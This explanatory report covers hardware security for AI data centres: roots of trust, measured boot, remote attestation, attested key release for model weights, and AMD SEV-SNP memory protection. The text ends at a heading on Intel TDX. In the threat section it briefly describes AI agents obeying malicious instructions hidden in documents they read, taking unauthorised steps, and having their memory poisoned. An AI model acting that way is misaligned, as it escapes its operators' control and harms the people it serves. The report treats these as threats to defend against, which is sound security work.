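# Hardware-based security for AI data centres: trusted computing, isolated processing and cyber resilience

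## What needs protecting in an AI data centre, and from whom?

Hardware-based security protects computers with mechanisms built into their chips and circuit boards rather than with software alone. In an AI data centre, where companies train large AI models and run them for customers, these mechanisms prove which software a machine is running, keep data hidden from the machine's own operator while the machine processes it, and help restore the machine after a break-in. Chipmakers developed most of them for ordinary laptops and servers and brought them to AI hardware only recently, so they do not yet suit it perfectly.

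Much of the interest comes from the value of what the machines hold. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Companies that own weights often run them on somebody else's machines.

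### The machine

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. Requests from outside arrive in the access zone. The computing zone holds the processors, the data storage zone holds the files, and administrators run everything from the management zone.

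A server in the computing zone has a host CPU (the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system) and several GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the model's arithmetic. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package, separate from the host's memory. Cloud servers usually also have a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines so that several customers can share one server. The hypervisor controls which part of the memory each customer gets, so it normally has access to all of the memory.

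The GB300 NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA sells as a single machine, gives a sense of scale. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, which joins every GPU in the rack to every other. The GPUs have 20 terabytes of memory in total, according to NVIDIA's specifications for its own version of the rack. Dedicated network cards carry traffic to GPUs in other racks, and a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, carries traffic to storage and the outside world.

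Servers also contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets operators manage the server remotely, over a separate network connection and independently of the main operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can switch the power off and on, change start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The DPU has its own BMC, and so does the NVLink switch tray of the previous rack generation, where it handles what NVIDIA calls "attestation and recovery". NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows that even the power shelves have a BMC port. An attacker who reaches the management network therefore has many of these powerful controllers to target.

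A full GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts of power and uses liquid cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave the control systems for power and cooling to a separate NIST effort, but note that an attack on those systems can take down the service as surely as an attack on the servers.

### One request and one set of weights

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the user's device encrypts it in transit with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used by secure websites. An AI gateway in the access zone receives the question, counts the usage, filters the content and routes the request to a server. Filtering and logging need plain text, so in an ordinary deployment the question is readable at the gateway and may stay readable in the logs long after the session ends.

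The question then reaches the serving software on a host CPU and sits in the host's memory. *Security Model*, a documentation page from Cohere, an AI company that sells hosted models, states that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". The serving software converts the text into tokens (pieces of words) and copies them to GPU memory, often over PCIe, the standard internal connection between a processor and its devices. The GPUs produce the answer token by token and keep intermediate results from the current conversation in their memory. The answer goes back the same way.

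The model weights start as an encrypted file in the storage zone. When the service starts, software on the host typically fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into GPU memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. If the model is too big for one GPU, the software splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the physical layout of weights in GPU memory, names the parties that could get at them during serving: other customers' virtual machines, GPUs on the same network that are not involved in the job, and anyone who can attach a probe to the bus.

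Without confidential computing, the picture is roughly this:

| Place | The user's request | The model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Encrypted | Not normally present |
| AI gateway and its logs | Readable | Not present |
| Storage | Encrypted, if the service keeps it | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Readable | Readable during loading |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Readable | Readable during loading |
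| GPU memory | Readable during the conversation | Readable as long as the service runs |
| NVLink | Intermediate results | Intermediate results, and weights if GPUs exchange them |

Engineers call stored data "data at rest" and data moving across a network "data in transit". Encryption protects both well. The readable entries in the table are mostly "data in use", which ordinary encryption cannot protect because a processor cannot multiply numbers encrypted this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) states that running a model requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs. The machine that processes the data must therefore hold the key at some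 point, and anyone with full control of that machine can take the key or wait until the data are decrypted.

Confidential computing attempts to close this gap by protecting data while they are in use. It processes them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter its code and data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes confidential computing as a layer on top of storage and network encryption. Those older layers remain necessary because an attacker could still steal the weights from a badly protected backup, however secure the TEE.

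### What an attacker might want

Most discussions start with the model's weights because a single file holds so much of what went into building the model. A rival would need computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how to rebuild the model, but a thief can run stolen weights with only modest computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND notes that it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

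A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A single rack can hold many copies, and a DPU that moves 400 gigabits per second could in principle send one out in 20 seconds. But a terabyte is also a conspicuous amount of data, which RAND counts in the defenders' favour. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the methods behind AI progress and finds them much harder to contain, since they spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Hardware security can do little to stop people from sharing these methods in conversation.

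User data and training data are separate assets from the model weights and have different owners. A hospital that sends patient records to a model may not care whether someone steals the weights, but it has legal duties regarding the records.

Integrity means that the machine runs the right model and software, unaltered, and computes correctly. An attacker might plant a back door in the firmware, poison the training data or change the weights of a model already in service. Guo and Tomlinson also describe a failure that needs no attacker, silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory testing gives wrong results without warning.

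Availability means that the service keeps running. In the largest facilities hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Attackers can also disrupt the service by flooding a model with requests that take a lot of computation to answer. Protecting secrets sometimes reduces availability, for example when a failed security check stops a machine from starting.

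### Who the attackers are

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information tied to a national research programme, lists theft of models, compromise of data, tampering or disruption, and harm from the actions of autonomous agents. Autonomous agents are a new kind of attacker rather than a new asset to protect. The older kinds of attacker differ mainly in the access they have when they begin an attack.

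A remote criminal attacks over the internet, looking for unpatched software or a careless employee's password. A malicious tenant, who rents space on the same hardware as the victim, may try to break out of a virtual machine into the host. The tenant may instead use a side channel, which leaks information through timing, memory access patterns or other by-products of computation and is easier to observe from a shared chip. If nobody clears a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data without any special skill.

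Insiders already have legitimate access, and the experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The cloud operator is also an insider, with control of the hypervisor, the BMCs and the building. A defence has to be designed differently if the operator is counted as a possible attacker. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a system for keeping users' data apart while they share a language model. The basic version guards against faulty or malicious serving software, on the assumption that the operating system and hypervisor can be trusted. A second version, GIFT-CC, drops that assumption, so its design must account for an administrator who inspects CPU memory, has a device read GPU memory directly, or tries a cold boot attack, which recovers data that linger in memory chips after the power goes off.

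The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For an ordinary cloud customer, this includes the hypervisor and the honesty of every administrator with access to the hypervisor. Much of hardware-based security consists of reducing what the customer has to trust.

States can do all of the above and also gain physical access to the equipment. They can tamper with it before delivery, recruit a technician, or install an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter traffic. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from password guessing to extortion and military takeover, and most have real-world precedents.

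Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools on their own, among the insiders. An agent may act on malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads, or take a step that nobody authorised. Isolation is poorly suited to this threat because a TEE protects the program inside it from the machine around it, so it does not guard against an agent running inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, concedes in its *Response to UK Government's "Secure AI infrastructure"* (2026) that isolation does nothing about an attacker who manipulates an agent's memory with false content. It recommends treating agents as untrusted and confining them separately.

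The parties to an ordinary transaction also have reason to distrust each other. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept from the model owner and the operator, the model owner wants the weights kept from the operator and the users, and the operator worries about malicious code from its tenants.

### RAND's five security levels

No facility can defend equally well against all of these attackers, and calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop.

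| Level | A system at this level can likely stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
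| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

For SL5 the wording is more cautious than the table suggests: RAND asks only that one could "plausibly" claim such protection.

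Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that builds on the levels below. SL1 already includes devices with a root of trust, a small, hard-to-change hardware component that must work correctly for every later check to be reliable. Confidential computing is added only at SL4, where RAND no longer accepts software assurances at critical points. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and called confidential computing for weights a major improvement that was not yet ready for production.

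The scale summarises expert judgement, and the experts disagreed widely about its highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND also considered only the theft of weights, so a facility could meet SL4 and still lose its service to a cooling failure. The analysis mostly assumes that the state attacker is foreign, so a company with reason to fear its own government is in a worse position than the levels imply.

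There is little public evidence of which level companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said this was an estimate. Several groups have begun to turn the levels into standards, and the programme of a workshop held by NIST (2026) includes talks on SL3 and SL5 standards.

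### One stolen account, three kinds of protection

The protections fall into three families: trusted computing, isolated processing and cyber resilience. To see how they differ, suppose a criminal tricks an administrator at a cloud company into giving up the password to an account with access to both the hypervisor and the management network. On an unprotected server, the criminal can copy the host's memory, including users' prompts, and try to steal the model weights. The criminal can also use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to install altered firmware, which will remain after the operator reinstalls the operating system and replaces the disks.

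Trusted computing reveals the altered firmware. In a measured boot, each stage of the start-up records a cryptographic hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. The hardware signs the record so that a remote system can check which hardware, firmware and software the machine is running. This process is called attestation. The owner of the weights can keep the decryption key on a separate system that releases it only to machines with approved measurements. Because the criminal's change alters the measurements, the server gets no key the next time it starts. But attestation does not detect a criminal who only reads memory with the administrator's normal tools, because this leaves the measurements unchanged.

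Isolated processing protects against that criminal. The model owner runs the service in a confidential virtual machine, which runs as a TEE and is shielded from the software that hosts it. A copy of its memory taken through the hypervisor then contains only encrypted data. This protects the weights only if the shielding extends to the GPUs. It also requires attestation, since otherwise the criminal could set up an imitation and wait for the owner to send it the key. Even with these protections, the criminal can still use the stolen account to shut the service down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud administrators normally have a control plane, a set of interfaces through which they can shut down or reconfigure services even when they cannot look inside them.

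Cyber resilience is the ability to keep essential functions running through an attack, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Here it means noticing the odd logins, cancelling the account, moving users to unaffected machines, restoring clean firmware from a protected copy and resuming any interrupted training from the last saved state. These steps cannot retrieve weights that an attacker has already copied out of the data centre. To prevent that copying, an operator can add a barrier outside the processor, such as a cross-domain solution, which is a gateway that lets only permitted information pass between systems of different trust levels.

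A criminal would cause more trouble by stealing the account of the person at the model owner's company who approves software. The criminal could then approve a version that leaks the weights. Its measurements would match the approved values, so the key system would release the key to a properly attested machine. The value of an attestation therefore depends on what the machine measures and who keeps the list of acceptable values.

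## How does a machine prove which software it is running?

Evidence of which software a machine is running has to come from a part of the machine that altered software cannot change, because altered software can produce the same report as the original. Computers therefore start collecting this evidence as soon as the power comes on, beginning with a small piece of code that nobody can rewrite.

### Secure boot and measured boot

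A chip first runs code from read-only memory, which the manufacturer fixed when it made the chip. This code is too small to do much, so it loads a larger program from flash memory. That program loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Flash memory has to be rewritable so that operators can install updates, but this also lets an attacker who controls the BMC put altered firmware there.

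In secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next stage and stops if the signature is wrong. The vendor signs its firmware with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, where software cannot replace it. A separate chip can also check the signature. Help Net Security's *Microchip expands Trust Shield with PQC-ready root of trust* (2026) describes the TS50x, a controller that holds the main chipset in reset until it has verified the firmware's signature.

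Measured boot records the hash of each boot stage and runs the stage whatever the hash is. Somebody else can check the recorded hashes later.

Secure boot and measured boot respond differently when signed firmware turns out to have a security hole. Suppose a vendor has signed versions 1 and 2 of its firmware, researchers find a hole in version 1, and an attacker then reinstalls that version. Secure boot accepts it because the signature is still valid, unless the chip also enforces a minimum version. Measured boot records the hash of version 1, so a remote system with a record of the hole can refuse to trust the machine. Secure boot does stop unsigned malware, whereas measured boot alone would record it and let it run. Servers can use both, and Microchip's larger TS1800 controller combines secure boot with attestation.

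Both methods depend on the first stage, so it is stored in read-only memory. If an attacker could change it, the altered code could skip the signature check and record the hash of the original firmware instead of the firmware it actually loaded.

### The extend rule

The recorded hashes need a safe place too, since malicious software that starts later could overwrite them in ordinary memory. Many machines use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with special registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. At start-up, the registers used for this purpose go back to a known value. After that, software can only "extend" them:

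new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. For three stages with measurements m1, m2 and m3, the final value is H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3).

A toy hash shows the effect. It appends the two-digit measurement to the two-digit register, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware, boot loader and kernel have the measurements 12, 34 and 56. In the right-hand column, an attacker has altered the boot loader, so its measurement is 35.

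| Stage recorded | Normal start | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Boot loader | 1234 → 70 | 1235 → 71 |
| Kernel | 7056 → 72 | 7156 → 75 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each step uses the result of the previous one. The order of the steps also affects the final value. If the machine recorded 12, 56 and 34, in that order, the register would end at 19.

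The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, which the firmware recorded before the boot loader ran. But the boot loader measures the kernel, so it could try to hide the change by recording a false value for the kernel. This works with the toy hash, where recording 53 instead of 56 brings the register back to 72. A real TPM uses a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

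The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, because the final value alone does not show which stage changed. Whoever checks the machine repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection, because the result from a falsified log would not match the register.

Confidential virtual machines use the same construction. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which a security processor inside the CPU goes through the virtual machine's initial memory page by page. For each page, it hashes together the previous result, a hash of the contents, the address, the page type and the access permissions, so the same code at a different address gives a different final value. Intel's counterpart, TDX, has one measurement for the initial contents and four registers that software can extend during start-up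 and afterwards.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

A measurement is useful to a remote party only if a trustworthy key has signed it. TPMs have their own keys, but many smaller components have no TPM. These can use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard for deriving an identity from a single secret inside the chip.

The manufacturer gives each chip a random secret. At power-on, the read-only code combines this secret with a hash of the first firmware stage, using a one-way function F, whose output does not reveal its inputs. It passes the result to that stage and locks the original secret away until the next restart. Each stage then does the same for the next:

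- secret 1 = F(device secret, H(stage 1))
- secret 2 = F(secret 1, H(stage 2))

Each stage derives a key pair from its secret and signs a certificate for the next stage's key that includes the next stage's measurement. These certificates form a chain that leads back to the manufacturer. If an attacker changes stage 1, the chip computes a different secret and therefore different keys, which the manufacturer's certificate does not cover. The altered firmware also cannot decrypt anything the original encrypted under its own secret.

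Legitimate updates also change the keys. AMD's scheme has a similar property, since the key that signs attestation reports is unique to each chip and firmware version, according to Asad and colleagues. After an update, the machine can keep signing with the old version's key until AMD makes the new certificate available. Verifiers have to allow for this delay, but they should also set a minimum version so that they reject signatures from firmware with known vulnerabilities.

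The components of a server also need to check each other, which they can do using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard set of messages between devices. For example, the CPU side requests a GPU's certificates and sends it a random number, which the GPU signs together with its measurements. The two can then establish keys for an encrypted session, so that the device that passed the check is also the one that receives the data.

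The certificates normally come from the manufacturer. Data-centre operators and their customers would like to add their own, so that they can recognise their equipment without relying on each vendor's system. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an organisation that hosts open chip designs, describes a specification for this. The specification currently relies on vendor-defined SPDM messages, but the organisation expects SPDM 1.5 to include it as standard.

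### Open designs for the root of trust

Every step so far assumes that the root of trust works, yet chipmakers have usually kept its design secret. Two open-source projects publish theirs.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware that chipmakers build into their own CPUs, GPUs, network chips and storage drives. It measures the code that the chip loads, then signs the measurements. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 without Intel (Larabel, 2022, *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*). Its specification is deliberately narrow, which makes it easier for competitors to agree on. According to a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*), the complete subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62% of which handle cryptography and keys.

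It is difficult to tell how widely companies use Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a BMC chip, adds root-of-trust features with Caliptra, which is useful because an attacker can do so much from a BMC. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells circuitry for generating and storing a chip's secret, claims that its product is already in ASPEED's Caliptra chips and in security systems from several unnamed memory makers. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* points out that an open specification does not get a chip through certification, so companies such as Rambus sell parts to use alongside it.

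Publishing Caliptra's design also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Caspia Technologies (2026) reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in it. Caspia sells the tool that produced these findings and has given details of only one type, which concerns resistance to deliberately induced faults, so it is hard to judge how serious the rest are.

OpenTitan's first product, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip. Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks now contained the chip and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*). Google's servers already have an in-house root of trust (Google Cloud, *Titan hardware chip*). Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked OpenTitan chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses and measured what information leaked from them. Its public account, *Laboratory Security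 Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, explains the methods but does not list individual weaknesses.

Earl Grey can already check firmware with a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. Quantum resistance matters more here than in ordinary software because nobody can replace the chip's read-only code if someone later breaks its signature scheme. OpenTitan (2026) plans a second generation with additional quantum-resistant algorithms and optional hardware that prevents common memory errors in the chip's firmware.

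### Remote attestation

Remote attestation has three roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove which software it is running. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine with a key or data. A model owner can be both verifier and relying party, or leave verification to a service.

A typical exchange has five steps:

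1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Software on the attester passes the nonce to the security hardware, which puts it into a report together with the measurements and signs the report.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the key that signed the report up to the chipmaker's root certificate, and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
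4. It checks the signature on the report and looks for its own nonce.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software that it considers acceptable.

Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good report and resend it after altering the machine. An altered machine could also relay the verifier's nonce to an unaltered machine and pass off that machine's report as its own. To prevent this, the unaltered machine generates a key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its report. The verifier then encrypts any secrets with that public key, so only the unaltered machine can decrypt them, even if an attacker forwarded the report.

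Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the chipmaker's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could replace a freshly downloaded one. They add that a valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. The verifier still has to check the report's contents, including whether debugging is off, because debugging lets the host look inside the virtual machine.

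A machine with GPUs needs evidence from both its CPU and its GPUs. Intel (2026) documents a service that handles both. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects a report from the CPU and reports from up to eight GPUs, and sends them to Intel. Intel checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, which compares them with its own reference values. Intel then returns one signed token with both results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can use a local verifier to check the GPU reports, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

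### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation provides protection when something valuable depends on its result. Suppose a company runs its model on rented GPUs and keeps the encrypted weights in the cloud provider's storage. The company runs its own key broker, a separate system that releases the decryption key.

The confidential virtual machine starts and asks the broker for the key to the model weights. The broker replies with a nonce. Software in the virtual machine generates a key pair, then requests a CPU report containing the nonce and the hash of its public key, and a GPU report containing the nonce. The broker checks both reports. Only if both pass does it encrypt the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and send it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU through an encrypted session.

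A fresh GPU report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere, but not that this virtual machine is connected to it. The software in the virtual machine establishes that connection, so the broker must first be able to trust that software. For this reason, Intel's documentation states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE.

The next table shows how far this gets against someone who wants to copy the weights.

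| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copies the encrypted file from storage | The attacker has the file but no key |
| Starts the virtual machine with an altered kernel | The CPU report fails and the broker keeps the key |
| Uses a GPU in debug mode | The GPU report fails and the broker keeps the key |
| Replays an old report | The nonce is wrong and the broker keeps the key |
| Forwards a report from an honest machine | The attacker cannot decrypt the broker's reply |
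| Gets a leaky version of the software approved | Both reports pass and the weights leak |
| Exploits a bug after the key has arrived | The reports passed earlier and the weights may leak |

Attested key release therefore limits which machines can decrypt the encrypted file, but it does not prevent anyone from copying it. Once a machine has the key, only the isolation of the TEE and the behaviour of the approved software protect the weights. Approved software with a network connection could send them anywhere. An attacker who steals a chip's attestation key can also forge a report that passes every check.

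The company can refuse later requests for a key, but it cannot take back one it has already sent. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by a security company, compares the broker with an alternative in which the virtual machine generates a disk key itself and seals it with a virtual TPM, so that only the same machine in the same state can recover it. This works without a network connection, but the owner cannot revoke the key, even after discovering a compromise. The broker seems the better choice for model weights, although the service cannot start if the broker is unreachable.

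### A test on Google Cloud

CENSUS also tried the whole procedure on rented early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, to find out whether a customer could attest both. Intel's combined service did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the team linked the two attestations itself.

Its client first sent a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine. The server created a certificate and returned a CPU report containing the nonce and the certificate's hash. After checking the report, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate. Over this connection, the server attested the GPU and returned the result, which the client checked with NVIDIA. The client uploaded its work only after this check. The full chain of checks succeeded, and CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as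 intended.

Most of the problems involved things the customer had to trust without being able to verify them. The team could rebuild one important component, the Intel program that signs CPU reports, from source code, and its hash matched Intel's version. It found no way to do this for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host. The report contains a hash of that module, but customers can only compare it with a value supplied by Intel or the cloud provider. The virtual machine's start-up firmware posed a similar problem, because Google offered a way to verify the binary but did not publish the source.

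CENSUS also found that Intel could technically re-sign a tampered report so that it looks valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a customer who distrusts Intel cannot rule it out by checking signatures. Using Intel's verification service means trusting another party, because its tokens are only as reliable as the service. CENSUS recommends comparing each token with the original report, and says a non-malicious bug it found during testing showed why this is necessary.

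The GPU report covered the firmware running on the GPU but not the driver, which is the software in the virtual machine that loads the firmware and sets up the encrypted session. A malicious driver could interfere with the session while the GPU's measurements remained correct. The CPU-side measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for example through a hash of the file system that contains it. A customer who checks only the two "pass" results could miss a malicious driver.

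Some of these findings are out of date. CENSUS tested a preview in April 2025, and by June 2026 Intel listed combined attestation for H100 and B200 GPUs, both on customers' own hardware and with some cloud providers. The newer tools are more convenient, but they do not make closed firmware easier to inspect.

### Who decides which measurements are acceptable?

A hash identifies software but is not evidence of its quality. If the approved kernel has a security hole, a machine running it will still pass attestation. A measurement taken at launch also stays the same if someone later breaks into the virtual machine. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, that evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it.

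Interpreting the attestation report takes continuous work because every update changes a hash, and the list of reference values has to change with it. For the machine in CENSUS's test, these values came from Intel for the TDX module, Google for the start-up firmware, NVIDIA for the GPU firmware, and the customer's own build for the operating system. If the list is out of date, a freshly patched machine gets no key and the service stays down. If the owner keeps old values on the list to avoid this, an attacker can start an old version with a known vulnerability.

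Owners can calculate the values for their own software in advance, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Asad and colleagues note that a single timestamp in a program is enough to change the measurement. They also note that AMD's launch measurement excludes, among other things, file systems that the virtual machine opens later and code that it downloads. To cover a file system, the owner can put its hash into the measured part of the start-up and have the kernel check each block against it, but downloaded code needs a separate check.

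On AMD processors, the owner can sign the expected measurement before launch, and the security processor will not start a virtual machine that does not match it. Later attestation reports identify the key that signed the approval, so a verifier can keep a short list of trusted signers instead of a long list of hashes. But anyone who controls a trusted signing key can then approve any software, which makes the account of the person who approves software an even better target for attackers.

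Public logs could make such an approval harder to hide. Vendors usually ship and sign BMC firmware as one large file. CHIPS Alliance describes a proposal by engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense in which the firmware's build system would enter every software package in a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit afterwards. At start-up, the machine would combine the packages' hashes into a single value and record it in a TPM register, so that a verifier could check each package against the log. The firmware could still include a malicious package, but the package would have a public log entry that others could examine.

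## How does a processor shield data from the operator of the machine?

Once a key broker releases the key to the model weights, the decrypted weights are in the memory of a machine that somebody else runs. The machine's hypervisor still has to schedule virtual machines and give them memory and devices, but a processor with confidential computing stops it from reading a protected virtual machine's memory or changing that memory without being detected.

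### From enclaves to confidential virtual machines

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015, on processors for personal computers. Costan and Devadas write in *Intel SGX Explained* that SGX aims to protect a computation on a machine where all the privileged software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, may be malicious. A developer puts the sensitive part of an application, such as the code that checks a fingerprint, into an enclave, a region of memory that only the enclave's own code can access.

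An enclave has a very small trusted computing base, consisting of the processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave. An attacker who takes over the operating system therefore still cannot read the enclave's memory.

But splitting an application takes a lot of work, and early SGX had only 128 MB of protected memory. A model with one billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about eight times as much. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes how customers nevertheless began to put whole applications into enclaves, contrary to the assumption that enclaves would stay small.

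Confidential virtual machines protect a complete virtual machine instead. A company can move an existing service into one, together with its operating system, libraries and drivers, without splitting anything. AMD's processors have supported the current version of its design, SEV-SNP, since 2021, according to Singh, in *SEV-SNP Overview*. Intel's TDX takes the same approach. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines differ in what the owner of the data has to trust:

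| Component | Ordinary virtual machine | SGX enclave | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Operating system inside the virtual machine | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Sensitive part of the application | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Rest of the application | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |

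A confidential virtual machine's trusted computing base is therefore smaller than an ordinary virtual machine's but much larger than an enclave's. It includes an operating system kernel with millions of lines of code, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel is inside the protected area. AMD's SEV-SNP partly addresses this risk by providing four privilege levels within each virtual machine. Asad and colleagues explain that a small program at the highest level can hold keys that the virtual machine's own kernel cannot read.

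### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's Secure Processor is a small Arm core that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It measures each confidential virtual machine at launch. It also generates a random key for each one and loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from memory. No software on the main cores can read the key, whatever its privileges.

The memory controller encrypts data as they leave the chip and decrypts them as they return. Inside the chip the data stay unencrypted, because decrypting them at every cache access would be too slow. Each memory request carries the number of the virtual machine that made it, and the controller uses this number to choose the key. A hypervisor that reads a virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

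The hypervisor could also learn secrets from the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. Whenever a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves these values to memory. AMD's first version of the technology left them in plain text, while SEV-SNP encrypts them. If the virtual machine needs something from the hypervisor, it writes the request to a shared, unencrypted page and reveals only what the request requires. Network and storage data also pass through shared pages, so the virtual machine must encrypt them first with ordinary software such as TLS.

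Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from tampering. Suppose a virtual machine keeps a list of cancelled passwords in memory. The hypervisor copies the encrypted page, waits until the virtual machine adds a password to the list, then restores the old ciphertext. The old page decrypts correctly, so the virtual machine accepts the cancelled password. This replay attack does not require the encryption key.

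AMD designed earlier versions of SEV for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor (AMD SEV-SNP white paper, 2020), whereas SEV-SNP assumes a malicious one. SEV-SNP's main addition is the reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records the page's owner, the address at which the owner should see the page, and whether the owner has accepted it. The table takes up about 0.4% of memory, or 8 GB on a server with 2 TB.

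The hardware checks the table before any software writes to a page, and only the owner may write. If the hypervisor tries to put the old password list back, it gets a page fault, an error that stops the access. The hypervisor's reads don't need this check because they return only ciphertext.

The hypervisor might try to replace the whole page instead. It controls the nested page table, which translates the addresses that a virtual machine uses into locations in physical memory. Asad and colleagues trace what happens when the hypervisor redirects address A from physical page X to physical page Y:

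1. At the start, the entry for X shows that the virtual machine owns the page at address A and has accepted it.
2. The hypervisor assigns Y to the same virtual machine at the same address. The hardware automatically marks Y as not yet accepted.
3. The hypervisor changes the nested page table so that A leads to Y.
4. The virtual machine reads from A. The hardware finds that nobody has accepted Y and raises an exception instead of returning data.
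5. The virtual machine has already accepted a page at A, so the exception can only mean that the hypervisor has switched pages. The virtual machine should shut down.

The last step depends on the software inside the virtual machine. If that software accepted Y, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at any time. With correct software, a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an exception.

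### Intel TDX

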